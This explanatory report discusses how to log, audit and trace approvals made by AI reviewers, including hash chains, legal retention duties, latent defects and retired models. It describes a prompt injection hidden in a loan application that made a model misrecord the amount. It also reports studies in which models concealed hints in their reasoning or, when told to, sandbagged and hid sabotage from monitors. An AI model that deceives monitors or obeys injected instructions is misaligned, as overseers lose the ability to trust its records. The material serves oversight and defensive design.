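Nolla's 95% is a real threshold, but 100 patients is a small sample. A system that truly agrees with doctors 92% of the time would still reach 95% in about 18% of such trials. The strength of the rule on hard stops depends on how many patients have one. If 10 of the 100 do and the system stops them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. If it also stopped another 50 in the second phase without a miss, the bound would fall to about 5%. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had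 tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could help a lot if outsiders can see how many were hard stops and who graded them.

Doctronic's first phase is also too small to reliably include rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 patients, with one renewal each, include no such case. Across all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the chance is still 29%. Tests on simulated patients with dangerous drug combinations would show whether the system catches such cases, and would take much less time than waiting for real ones.

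The length of the record also depends on people following the plan. The agreement calls for doctors to review every decision in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes the company sampling 10% of cases. That would cut the evidence from 1,000 patients to about 100 just as the doctors stop checking renewals in advance.

The phases are also measured in patients, but the proposal in the agreement calls for regular updates and training on outcomes. Patient 1 and patient 250 could therefore get different versions of the tool, and their combined record would not measure how well either version performs. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, warned in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it faced at the start. A plan like the FDA's would have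 required Doctronic to list those changes in advance, along with the test each must pass.

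## What to log when an AI system approves something

A track record shows how often a version errs, but not why it missed a particular defect. Suppose that in March the payments company's AI reviewer approves a change that retries card charges after a time-out, and in November customers complain that they paid twice. The version that approved the change is no longer in service, and no instance has any memory of the review. The company has to rely on its *decision log*, the stored record of what it gave the reviewer, which version did the review and what the reviewer decided.

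*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model, instructions and settings were in use that day and who had approved them. Many firms would struggle to find this out because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

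### One approval in full

US auditing has a good test for whether a record is complete. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the papers what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. An approval record should do the same for an engineer who joins the payments company years later. Here is the record for the March change, with invented details:

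| Field | Entry for change 38,916 | What a stranger can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Full text of the change, its hash and the code it modified; a coding agent wrote it at an engineer's request | Whether the code that went live is the code the reviewer read |
| Version | Provider's dated model name; hashes of instructions, documents, tools and settings; fingerprint test passed that morning | Whose track record the miss belongs to |
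| Instructions | Full text, including "ignore error handling in test files" | Whether the company told the reviewer to overlook the defect |
| Evidence consulted | Seven source files and two pages of the payment rules | Which relevant pages the reviewer never opened |
| Tool results | 409 tests passed, 3 skipped because the simulated bank didn't respond | Whether any test could have exposed the second charge |
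| Verdict | Approved to take effect without a person | What authority the reviewer used |
| Stated reasons | "Retries stop after two attempts, and the tests pass" | Whether the reasons fit the rest of the record |
| Confidence | 8.4 out of 10, with a pass mark of 8 | How close the call was |
| Human action | None required, none taken | Whether anyone else had a chance to stop it |
| Times | Verdict 14:06:31, record stored 14:06:32, change live 14:06:40 | Whether the record came first |

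An engineer who opens this record in November can find two likely causes in a few minutes. The three skipped tests were the ones that use the simulated bank, and the record doesn't list the page on retry rules among the pages the AI consulted. If the company had kept only the verdict and the stated reasons, she would have read that the tests passed.

The company needs full copies as well as hashes. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a file is the original, but not to rebuild a lost file. The company also needs to store the reviewer's output, because running the reviewer again may give a different one. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) sent 50 loan applications to a model twice with the same prompt, seed and temperature, and one of the 50 outputs changed.

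If a person acted, the record should include what that person saw on the screen, and the person should sign with a key that the AI system can't use. The log should also include rejections, because without them the company can't count false alarms or notice someone resubmitting the same code until it passes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which every decision produces exactly one entry and every refusal includes its reason.

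### Three entries in a chain

After an expensive miss, somebody may want to improve the record. A *hash chain* makes such edits visible. Each entry contains its own contents, the hash of the entry before it, and a new hash calculated from both. Ojewale and colleagues start their chain from a fixed word, "GENESIS", since the first entry has no predecessor. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), three entries might look like this:

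| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change 38,915 rejected | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Change 38,916 approved, 3 tests skipped | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Change 38,917 approved | b402 | 19fa |

Suppose an engineer wants to hide the skipped tests:

1. He changes entry 2 to "all tests passed". Anyone who recalculates its hash now gets 5d93, which doesn't match the stored b402.
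2. He replaces the stored b402 with 5d93. Entry 3 still gives b402 as the hash of its predecessor, so the chain breaks there instead.
3. He writes 5d93 into entry 3 and recalculates that entry's own hash, which becomes e870. All the hashes match again, and nobody can tell from the log alone that he touched it.

Someone outside the company who had received the final hash, 19fa, on the day would detect the change, because the log now ends in e870. That one hash is enough to check all three entries, since each hash depends on everything before it. Without an outside copy of the final hash, the chain exposes tampering only by people who can't rewrite the rest of the log, and the engineers who run the log usually can.

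Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With a chain alone, their checker caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the last entry, which no later entry refers to. It caught none of the forks, in which someone writes a second, internally consistent history. When they also placed codes on a public blockchain at regular intervals, their checker caught all the tampering.

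The payments company may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where both sides already trust it. They recommend the blockchain for firms that haven't agreed on a neutral party. For the payments company, emailing the latest hash to its auditor and insurer every day would be a large improvement over nothing.

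Entries written since the last outside copy can still be rewritten, so a daily email leaves up to a day of entries exposed. A hash chain also can't detect entries that were false when written. Someone who gains control of the logging software can write false entries from then on, and the hashes will still match.

### Writing the record before the approval takes effect

Most systems log an approved change only after it goes live. If the software crashes before writing the log entry, the change is live with no record, and an investigator can't tell whether the software crashed or someone deliberately bypassed the reviewer.

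Arslan's system, Janus, reverses the order. It works in four steps:

1. The AI system proposes an action, and Janus stores the proposal in a signed hash chain.
2. Any answer from outside, such as a person's approval or the result of a rule-based check, goes into the same chain.
3. A gate decides using only what the chain contains, and Janus stores the verdict.
4. The action takes effect once the verdict is safely on disk.

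If the system records each approval before it takes effect, a crash can leave a record of one that never did. This does little harm, and a later entry can clear it up. If the release software refuses any change without a record, a live change with no entry is a warning sign. Whoever wrote the record also couldn't know at that point how the approval would turn out. Because the gate uses only recorded facts, an outsider with a copy of the log can recompute each verdict without running the model.

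Arslan killed the Janus software at 225 points across two sets of tests, and each time it resumed and reached the right outcome. He then tried it on a simulated lending desk with a limit of 5,000 euros per loan. When the prompt left out the limit, Google's Gemma 4 model approved six loans above it, including 15,000 euros for solar panels. An ordinary agent paid all six, but Janus paid none because a small program compared each amount with the limit.

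That comparison favors Janus less than it seems to. Arslan points out that an ordinary agent with the same three-line check would also have paid no bad loans, and that neither system paid one when the prompt stated the limit. Janus added the evidence, by recording the model's grounds, the amount and the refusal in the chain before anything happened. In this experiment, the refusal took effect only if the agent's own software obeyed it. Janus can also sit between an agent and its tools and hold the action itself, but the lending experiment didn't test that mode. Nobody except Arslan has used the system yet.

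While designing the experiment, he found a flaw in how Janus handled approvals. A person approved a payment of 100, and the agent changed the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was still open. Janus counted the approval for the new amount because he had tied it to the attempt and not to the amount. His audit tool passed the log because every entry was valid by itself. His first fix left five ways around it, which he and later reviewers closed one by one.

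The payments company can avoid this by tying each approval to the hash of the exact change. The release software then rejects any code with a different hash, even if the author only fixed a typo after the review.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A sound log shows what the reviewer received, which tools it ran, what it decided and when, but not whether the decision was right or the input accurate. In Arslan's experiment, one applicant asked for 40,000 euros and hid an instruction in the application to record the amount as 4,000. The model did so, and every later check used the wrong figure, which was also the one in the log. A log therefore needs the original item as well as the model's summary of it.

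The AI's stated reasons are harder to trust than anything else in the log. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested such reasons in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but newer ones don't necessarily disclose more.

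When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

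These tests give deployers less reason to rely on reading the reviewer's reasoning, though they don't show that Astra would give false reasons for approving a code change. OpenAI obtained most of the results by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and it found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The problem may also grow. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend Astra's looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, until nobody can follow how a model reasons.

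Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because it varies between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers to store it. The payments company should still keep the short reasons that come with each verdict, because it can check many of them. For example, one reason given is "The tests pass", but the tool results in the same record show that three tests never ran.

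An engineer can test whether a reviewer's stated reason affected its verdict. If the logged reason for approving a retry is that retries stop after two attempts, she can raise the limit to 200 and submit the change again. If the reviewer still approves it for the same reason, it probably wasn't relying on the limit. Verdicts can flip by chance, so she would need several runs of each variant. She has to do this on a sample of approvals, while that version of the reviewer is still available.

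### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging rules for AI systems. They cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to the amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the other documents that financial law requires. A national authority with a good reason can ask a provider for logs that the provider controls.

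None of this was binding in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose, such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use on those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An AI reviewer that gets new weights every six months might not stay exempt for long, though no court has ruled on what counts as a significant change for such a system.

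The Act doesn't require hash chains. A payments company in the EU whose code reviewer falls outside the Act's high-risk classes may still have duties under other rules. Arslan cites EU rules on technology risk in finance that require firms to protect logs "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access".

US auditors face stricter rules, which date from the years after Arthur Andersen shredded its Enron papers. Under a rule that resulted from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of public companies must keep their audit papers for seven years. After the deadline for completing the file, they may not remove documents, but they may add them if they record the date, a name and the reason. Wilfully destroying the papers early is a crime. An audit firm that lets an AI reviewer check part of a company's accounts should assume that the reviewer's record belongs in the file.

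### How long to keep the log, and in whose hands

Keeping records for six months is too short for the payments company, which could delete the March record in September, two months before the first complaint. A better guide is how long someone can still make a claim. Under the EU's new product liability rules, that is usually ten years after the product went on the market, and up to 25 when an injury was slow to appear. The payments company's losses are mostly financial, so seven years seems reasonable, but a hospital would need longer.

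Storage is cheap enough that cost shouldn't decide this. Suppose each review produces ten log events and 2 megabytes of code, documents and test output:

- **Log entries.** At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, 2 million events a year take about 1 gigabyte.
- **Outside copies.** They project 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events for codes on a low-cost blockchain, or about 46 dollars a year.
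- **Full contents.** Seven years of reviews fill 2,800 gigabytes. At an assumed 0.02 dollars per gigabyte per month, that costs about 670 dollars a year.

Writing the record first also adds little delay. Janus took a median of about 5 milliseconds per step on a lightly loaded machine, which is negligible in a review that lasts a minute. The delay grew to 66 milliseconds with 256 requests at once, and Arslan found that splitting up the log would remove only a small part of it.

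Who holds the log matters more. If the reviewer runs on the provider's servers and only the provider keeps the records, the payments company would have to ask its opponent for the evidence in any dispute between them. The company should hold the full log and write a right to export it into the contract. The team that runs the reviewer shouldn't be able to delete entries, and the log's latest hashes should go to someone with no stake in hiding a problem the reviewer missed.

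A complete log contains things the company must protect, such as security-critical code, customers' details and the provider's confidential material. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic facts in the chain and encrypt each event's contents with its own key. An auditor investigating three approvals out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the other 997. The system derives these keys from a single batch key, so anyone who forces the company to hand over that key can read the whole batch.

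Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed references for records that cross company boundaries. The provider could sign a statement confirming which model version answered a request, without handing over its internal logs. Hashes need care too, because someone can recover a hashed card number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

Privacy law may also require the company to erase a customer's data after a time, but nothing can be deleted from the chain. The company can instead destroy the encryption keys, which makes the contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact. It has to destroy the batch key too, because it could use that key to recreate the individual keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies European privacy law.

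### Whether recording less pays

A firm with a perfect log also has perfect evidence against itself. Suppose a merchant claims 500,000 dollars from the payments company over a bad change and has to show that the company was careless. Assume that the company was careless in half of such cases and that a full log would show it. Without the log, the merchant can prove carelessness only 20% of the time. The chances of winning are invented, but the order is plausible:

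| The company | The court | Merchant's chance of winning | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a full log | Can't order disclosure | 20% | 100,000 dollars |
| Keeps a full log | Orders disclosure | 50% | 250,000 dollars |
| Keeps no log | Can order only what exists | 20% | 100,000 dollars |
| Keeps no log | Treats the gap as evidence of carelessness | 90% | 450,000 dollars |

Where courts can't order disclosure, a company can keep a log to find its own mistakes without paying more in court. If courts could order disclosure but didn't count a missing log against the company, it would save 150,000 dollars per claim by keeping no log, so a log would have to prevent three average misses per claim to be worth keeping. If a missing log did count against the company, having no log would cost it 200,000 dollars more per claim than having one.

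With these numbers, the company is better off with a log if courts draw that conclusion in more than about 43% of cases.

The EU and Italian presumptions described earlier apply most clearly to a firm that has evidence and refuses to hand it over. A firm that never made a record may have a better excuse. A duty to log removes much of that excuse, because under both regimes breaching the duty can itself lead to a presumption against the firm. For high-risk AI systems, that duty takes effect with the postponed parts of the AI Act. Until then, a careful deployer that keeps logs can be worse off in court than a careless one that keeps none.

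Reviewers of ordinary code may never have such a duty, so customers and insurers would have to create one by contract. A merchant could insist that any approval without a complete record counts as careless, and an insurer could refuse to pay for a miss that the payments company can't document. The company has its own reason to agree, because it would need the log to collect from its provider if the reviewer missed more than the contract allowed.

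## Tracing defects after the reviewer that passed them is retired

When customers complained about double charges in November, the payments company could see from its log what the reviewer had been given in March, but it had replaced that version of the reviewer in July. Many defects will be discovered only after the reviewer that passed them has been replaced, because serious software defects often stay hidden for years and providers often withdraw a model little more than a year after releasing it. A *latent defect* is one that was present at approval but becomes apparent only later.

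### Defects that outlast their reviewers

Software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker can exploit, are the best-documented latent defects. A project's history records the dates of the changes that introduced and fixed a flaw. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the time between the two for more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was 1,501 days, about four years, and the median was about three years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to more than eight in the network tool tcpdump.

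The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, so the share of vulnerabilities still hidden $t$ days after they entered the code is about

$$e^{-t/1501}$$

On such a curve, a flaw that has stayed hidden for three years is no more likely to surface next month than one introduced yesterday.

Qu (2026) looked at 125,183 bugs of all kinds in Linux and found shorter lifetimes, with an average of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 (*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*).

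| Time since the defect entered the code | Vulnerabilities still hidden (from the curve) | Linux bugs still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 43% |
| 5 years | 30% | 13.5% |
| 10 years | 9% | 4.2% |

Both datasets contain only defects that somebody found, so the true shares are probably higher. People may also be getting faster at finding bugs. Of the Linux bugs introduced in 2022, 69% were found within a year, compared with 54% of those from 2018. This comparison overstates any improvement, because the slowest bugs from 2022 haven't been found yet.

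Defects in a payments system will also vary in how long they take to come to light. Customers notice a double charge quickly, but a flaw that lets thieves empty accounts may go unnoticed until a thief finds it. If the company's defects took as long to surface as the vulnerabilities did, about 18% would be found after the seven years it planned to keep its log.

Buildings can hide defects for decades. From the 1950s to the 1990s, British builders used a lightweight concrete called RAAC in many flat roofs. In 2018 a RAAC roof collapsed at a school in Kent, on a weekend when the building was empty. In 2023 the government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings or parts of buildings that contained RAAC. Many of the people who had approved those roofs must have retired by then.

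### How long a model stays available

Providers publish the dates on which they shut models down. These come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI, with each model's age counted from the date in its version name:

| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
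| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

Suppose a firm had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review code for all 14 months it was available. If its approvals were spread evenly over that time and the defects took as long to surface as the vulnerabilities did, about 87% of the defects it passed would surface after the shutdown.

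Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may give only two weeks for previews, and less if safety or compliance requires it. Once a model is retired, ordinary requests to it fail.

Other parts of a reviewer can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts, so a deployer that kept its reviewer's instructions only there would lose them. The newest version of Anthropic's interface rejects sampling settings such as temperature, so a script that reruns an old reviewer may fail even if the model is still available.

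### Why one miss is evidence about every approval

Suppose an engineer had reviewed the March change and missed the retry because a phone call interrupted him. He might well have caught the same fault the next morning, so the company would learn little about his other approvals. Each version of an AI reviewer uses the same weights and instructions for every change. If it passed the retry because it doesn't link time-outs to double charges, it has probably passed similar faults in other changes.

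The size of this effect depends on how likely a blind spot was to begin with. Suppose the company thought there was a 10% chance that the version was blind to this kind of defect and missed 90% of cases, and a 90% chance that it missed only 5%. After one miss, the chance that it is blind becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The miss rate that the company should expect for this defect rises from 13.5% to about 62%.

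One version of the AI reviewer handles all 100,000 changes, so its blind spots can affect any of them. Human inspectors have blind spots too, such as a rule they never learned, but 25 engineers won't all have the same one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research on software tests in which the errors of model-written checkers clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread.

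A miss can still be due to chance, because two runs of the same version sometimes disagree. If the version is still available, the company should submit the March change to it several times. If the version approves the change every time, it probably can't detect this kind of defect. If it approves the change in two runs out of five, it can detect the defect, but not reliably.

### Finding the others

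A *look-back review* re-examines past approvals after someone discovers a miss. The payments company could carry it out in six steps:

1. Trace the failure to the change that caused it, and describe the type of defect.
2. Pull every change from the log that could contain the same defect.
3. Estimate how many more defective changes the version approved.
4. Re-review the matching changes, starting with those that could do the most damage.
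5. Tell the people who need to act.
6. Correct the track record.

Tracing a defect to the change that introduced it can be hard. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) did this for confirmed vulnerabilities at Airbnb. An AI assistant compared each fix with the code's history and proposed the changes most likely to have introduced the flaw, and a person checked the answer. The researchers could confirm a single responsible change for 40 vulnerabilities. They excluded flaws that came from outside libraries and those whose origin was unclear because the code had later been rewritten.

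They also left out flaws that took more than one change to create. For example, one change may add vulnerable code behind a switch that is off, and a later one may turn the switch on. The reviewer of each change may have had nothing to object to, so the payments company should check what the reviewer could have known before counting either approval as a miss.

Linux developers make bugs easier to trace by tagging fixes with the change that caused the bug, although Qu found a proper tag on only about 28% of fixes. The payments company could require this tag on every fix.

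The description of the defect determines how wide the search is. Searching for "a card retry that charges twice" would miss a refund or a payout with the same fault, which a search for "any action that moves money and repeats after a time-out" would find. The search should also cover the reviewer versions before and after the one that erred, since they may have the same weakness.

### Four defects in 2,000 changes

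Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 changes the version reviewed in its six months touched code that can repeat a payment. If 1 in 500 of those 2,000 had the defect, the version reviewed 4 defective changes. If it misses 40% of such cases, it approved 1.6 of the 4 on average and rejected 2.4.

If the defects arise independently, the number still hidden averages 1.6 minus the share that would normally have surfaced by now, which leaves 1.2 if that share is a quarter. Subtracting the one defect already found would leave only 0.6, which is too low. The 1.6 is an average that includes versions that approved no defects, and the complaint in November rules those out. A complaint is also more likely when several defects got through.

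The 40% is the weakest number here. If the old version still runs, the company can write 25 variants of the defect and count how many it approves. If the version is gone, the company has to work with a range:

| Miss rate on this type of defect | Defects approved | Still hidden | Chance that at least one is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.7 | 93% |

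The rejections in the log can narrow the range. If the reviewer version rejected six changes for this defect, it could detect it, and the defect was more common than 1 in 500. If it never rejected a change for this defect, either it couldn't detect it or very few changes contained it.

Re-reading all 2,000 changes would take an engineer 500 hours and cost 40,000 dollars. The 1.2 hidden defects would cause about 60,000 dollars of damage at the average cost of a miss. Re-reading everything is worth it if engineers catch nearly all of the hidden defects, but not if they catch only half.

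Reading the highest-stakes changes first prevents more damage per dollar. Suppose 400 of the changes handle large transfers and carry three quarters of the expected damage. Reading them costs 8,000 dollars and prevents about 22,500 dollars of damage even if the engineers catch only half of the defects. The other 1,600 changes would cost 32,000 dollars to read and carry only 15,000 dollars of expected damage.

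The company can write a program that finds every payment request that repeats without a reference number that would let the bank recognise a duplicate. The program doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and before relying on it, the company can check that it finds the March change.

Checking a random sample can't show that the remaining changes are free of defects. If an engineer reads a random 300 of the 2,000 changes and finds no defects, the other 1,700 could still contain as many as 18, at 95% confidence.

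### What to do with the results

Some of the 2,000 changes will have been overwritten since, so the company has to look at the current code as well as the old changes. An AI model may be better at one of these tasks than at the other. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri compared three models and found that GPT-5.5 caught the most vulnerabilities (57%) when reading the changes that introduced them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most (69%) when searching the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix. Each test had only about 40 to 50 cases, so the margins of error are roughly 13 to 15 percentage points.

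Fixing the code doesn't help customers who have already paid twice, so the company should also search its payment records for identical charges made within a few minutes of each other. The search finds the harm directly, including harm from defects that later edits removed by accident.

The company then has to refund those customers and warn its insurer. It should also tell the provider, because other deployers may use the same model for similar work. If thieves could exploit the flaw, the company should fix it before publicizing it.

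The company then records the misses in the retired version's record, in a separate row from those that random checks found, so that the targeted search doesn't inflate that version's miss rate. The company should also submit the March change to the version now in service and, if that version approves it too, suspend that version's authority over code that moves money.

### Asking the successor

The current version could re-review all 2,000 changes for 500 dollars, at 0.25 dollars a review. How useful this would be depends on its miss rate for defects that its predecessor passed, which may be very different from its overall miss rate. If it missed 10% of all defects, independently of the old version, it would find almost all of the expected 1.2 hidden defects. If it missed 60% of the defects the old version missed, it would find about 0.5 on average, and a clean result would give little reassurance.

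Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Two closely related Meta models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

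Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors than models from different companies. Accurate models also tended to agree more when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. A stronger successor may therefore make fewer mistakes overall without being much better at finding the defects the old version missed.

These were exam questions and older models, but recent work on AI judges points the same way:

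- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors stayed correlated when judges moved up to each vendor's higher tier.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent ones.

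A model from another provider can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code written by one AI model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model didn't find significantly fewer, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper has one author and hasn't been peer reviewed.

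In the same data, two reviews by one model shared only about half of their combined findings. Re-running the retired version on its old approvals would therefore catch some of the defects it missed, but it would miss the ones it consistently fails to detect again. The old version is more useful for measuring how often it missed the defect than for finding the missed cases.

Before trusting the successor with a look-back, the company should test it on the March change and about 30 variants. If it catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for this defect is about 10%, assuming the variants differ enough to count as independent cases.

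### Keeping the old weights

Re-running a retired version requires its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI makes no comparable promise on its retirements page, but says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

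Anthropic hasn't promised customers access to the stored models. It says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and that it hopes to make past models available again at some point. Its reasons for keeping the weights include research and the models' possible welfare, but not tracing old errors. Before retiring each model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and preferences, but an interview won't explain why one instance approved a particular change.

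*On model weight preservation* argues that storing a model with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in building biological weapons, could be reckless, because someone might steal the weights or the model might copy itself to outside servers. A provider could delete models in such extreme cases and still keep its ordinary code reviewers.

A deployer needs much less than public access to a retired model. It could ask the provider to agree in the contract to run up to a few hundred test cases on the model within seven years. The provider wouldn't have to keep the model online, and the deployer would need the tests only after the reviewer missed a serious defect. The deployer would also have to keep its own instructions, documents and tools, because the weights alone aren't enough to reproduce the reviewer. A firm that uses a model with public weights can keep a copy of them.

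If the provider refuses, the deployer can use the notice period to run the old version on several thousand planted defects of every type it can think of, and store the verdicts. Sixty days is enough time for this. When a miss surfaces three years later, the deployer may already know the old version's miss rate for that type of defect.

### When the claim comes too late

A victim who finds a defect late may also have lost the right to claim. The EU sets an overall limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Within that limit, a victim generally has to sue within three years of when they learned, or could have learned, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

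The ten-year limit on suing starts when the product goes on the market or into service, not when the reviewer approves the work. Suppose a hospital's AI reviewer goes on the market in January 2027 and clears a scan with a visible tumour in March 2028. If the patient learns of the miss in 2030, she has until 2033 to sue. If she learns of it in 2038, she is past the normal limit of January 2037 and needs a court to accept that the injury was slow to appear. If the hospital were still using the reviewer in December 2036, a patient whose scan it cleared that month could have only a few weeks to sue.

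A substantial modification starts a new ten-year liability period, so a provider that retrains its reviewer may remain liable for longer. The ten-year cut-off is also open to challenge. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses whether the limit in the older directive is compatible with the right to an effective remedy when an illness gets worse over time.

These limits apply to claims by injured people. The directive does not affect claims under national contract law (EUR-Lex), so national rules decide how long the payments company has to bring a claim against its provider. In England that is usually six years from the breach of contract, even if nobody knew about the breach. If the exponential curve is right, about 23% of vulnerabilities would still be hidden by then. The company could ask for a contract in which the period starts when it discovers that the reviewer missed a defect.

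Construction law gives owners time to discover hidden defects. In France, builders are liable for serious defects for ten years after the owner accepts the building, and they must insure that liability. In England and Wales, a 2022 law set the time limit for claims over homes unfit to live in at 30 years for homes finished before it took effect and 15 years for those finished later. This made some builders liable again for work they had thought was too old for a claim.

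### Insurance after the work has stopped

Professional liability insurance is usually *claims-made*, so it covers only claims that arrive while the policy runs. Suppose the payments company has such a policy in 2027, when its reviewer approves a defective change, and a merchant files a claim in 2030. The 2027 insurer owes nothing, and the 2030 insurer pays if its policy covers work done in 2027.

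A claim made in 2030 over work approved in 2027 may not be covered. The company may have stopped buying cover, it may have changed to an insurer that covers only work done after a recent date, or its 2030 policy may exclude AI even if the 2027 one didn't. Firms that let a model approve work today are therefore exposed to any exclusions insurers add over the next decade.

A look-back can leave the company uninsured for the defects it finds, because a new policy normally excludes defects the company already knew about. Many claims-made policies let a company report a likely claim in advance, so that the current insurer has to deal with it whenever it arrives. The company should do that as soon as it finds the second defect, and certainly before it renews.

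Professionals who retire buy *run-off cover*, which pays for claims that arrive after they stop work. When a law firm in England closes, its insurer has to provide six years of it. A company that retires an AI reviewer doesn't need run-off cover as long as it keeps renewing a policy that covers the approvals of every past version. A policy that names one tested model is riskier, and the company should ask whether old approvals are still covered after that model is withdrawn.

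A company that closes needs run-off cover. Without it, a merchant who discovers the loss later can claim only from what is left in the insolvency, and can claim nothing once the company has been wound up. Three years after Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies, it paid $65 million to investors in WorldCom, a client whose accounts had been false. That was about 1% of the total those investors recovered.

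The payments company's log should also remain available after the company closes, because merchants and insurers will need it. The company's owners could pay for storage in advance and leave the log with an outside custodian.

If the provider closes, the deployer can no longer recover a share of the loss from it, and probably loses access to the stored weights too, since Anthropic's promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company does. A buyer of the provider's technology may not take on the provider's debts. The deployer can protect its access to the weights by having a third party hold a copy that the deployer may use if the provider fails. Few providers of secret models would agree to that, so it's more realistic to ask for a guarantee from a parent company or for insurance that continues after the provider stops trading.

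Patients injured by an AI reviewer whose maker has disappeared are worse off, because they had no contract in which to ask for any of this. The EU directive lets member states compensate such victims through national schemes but doesn't require it.
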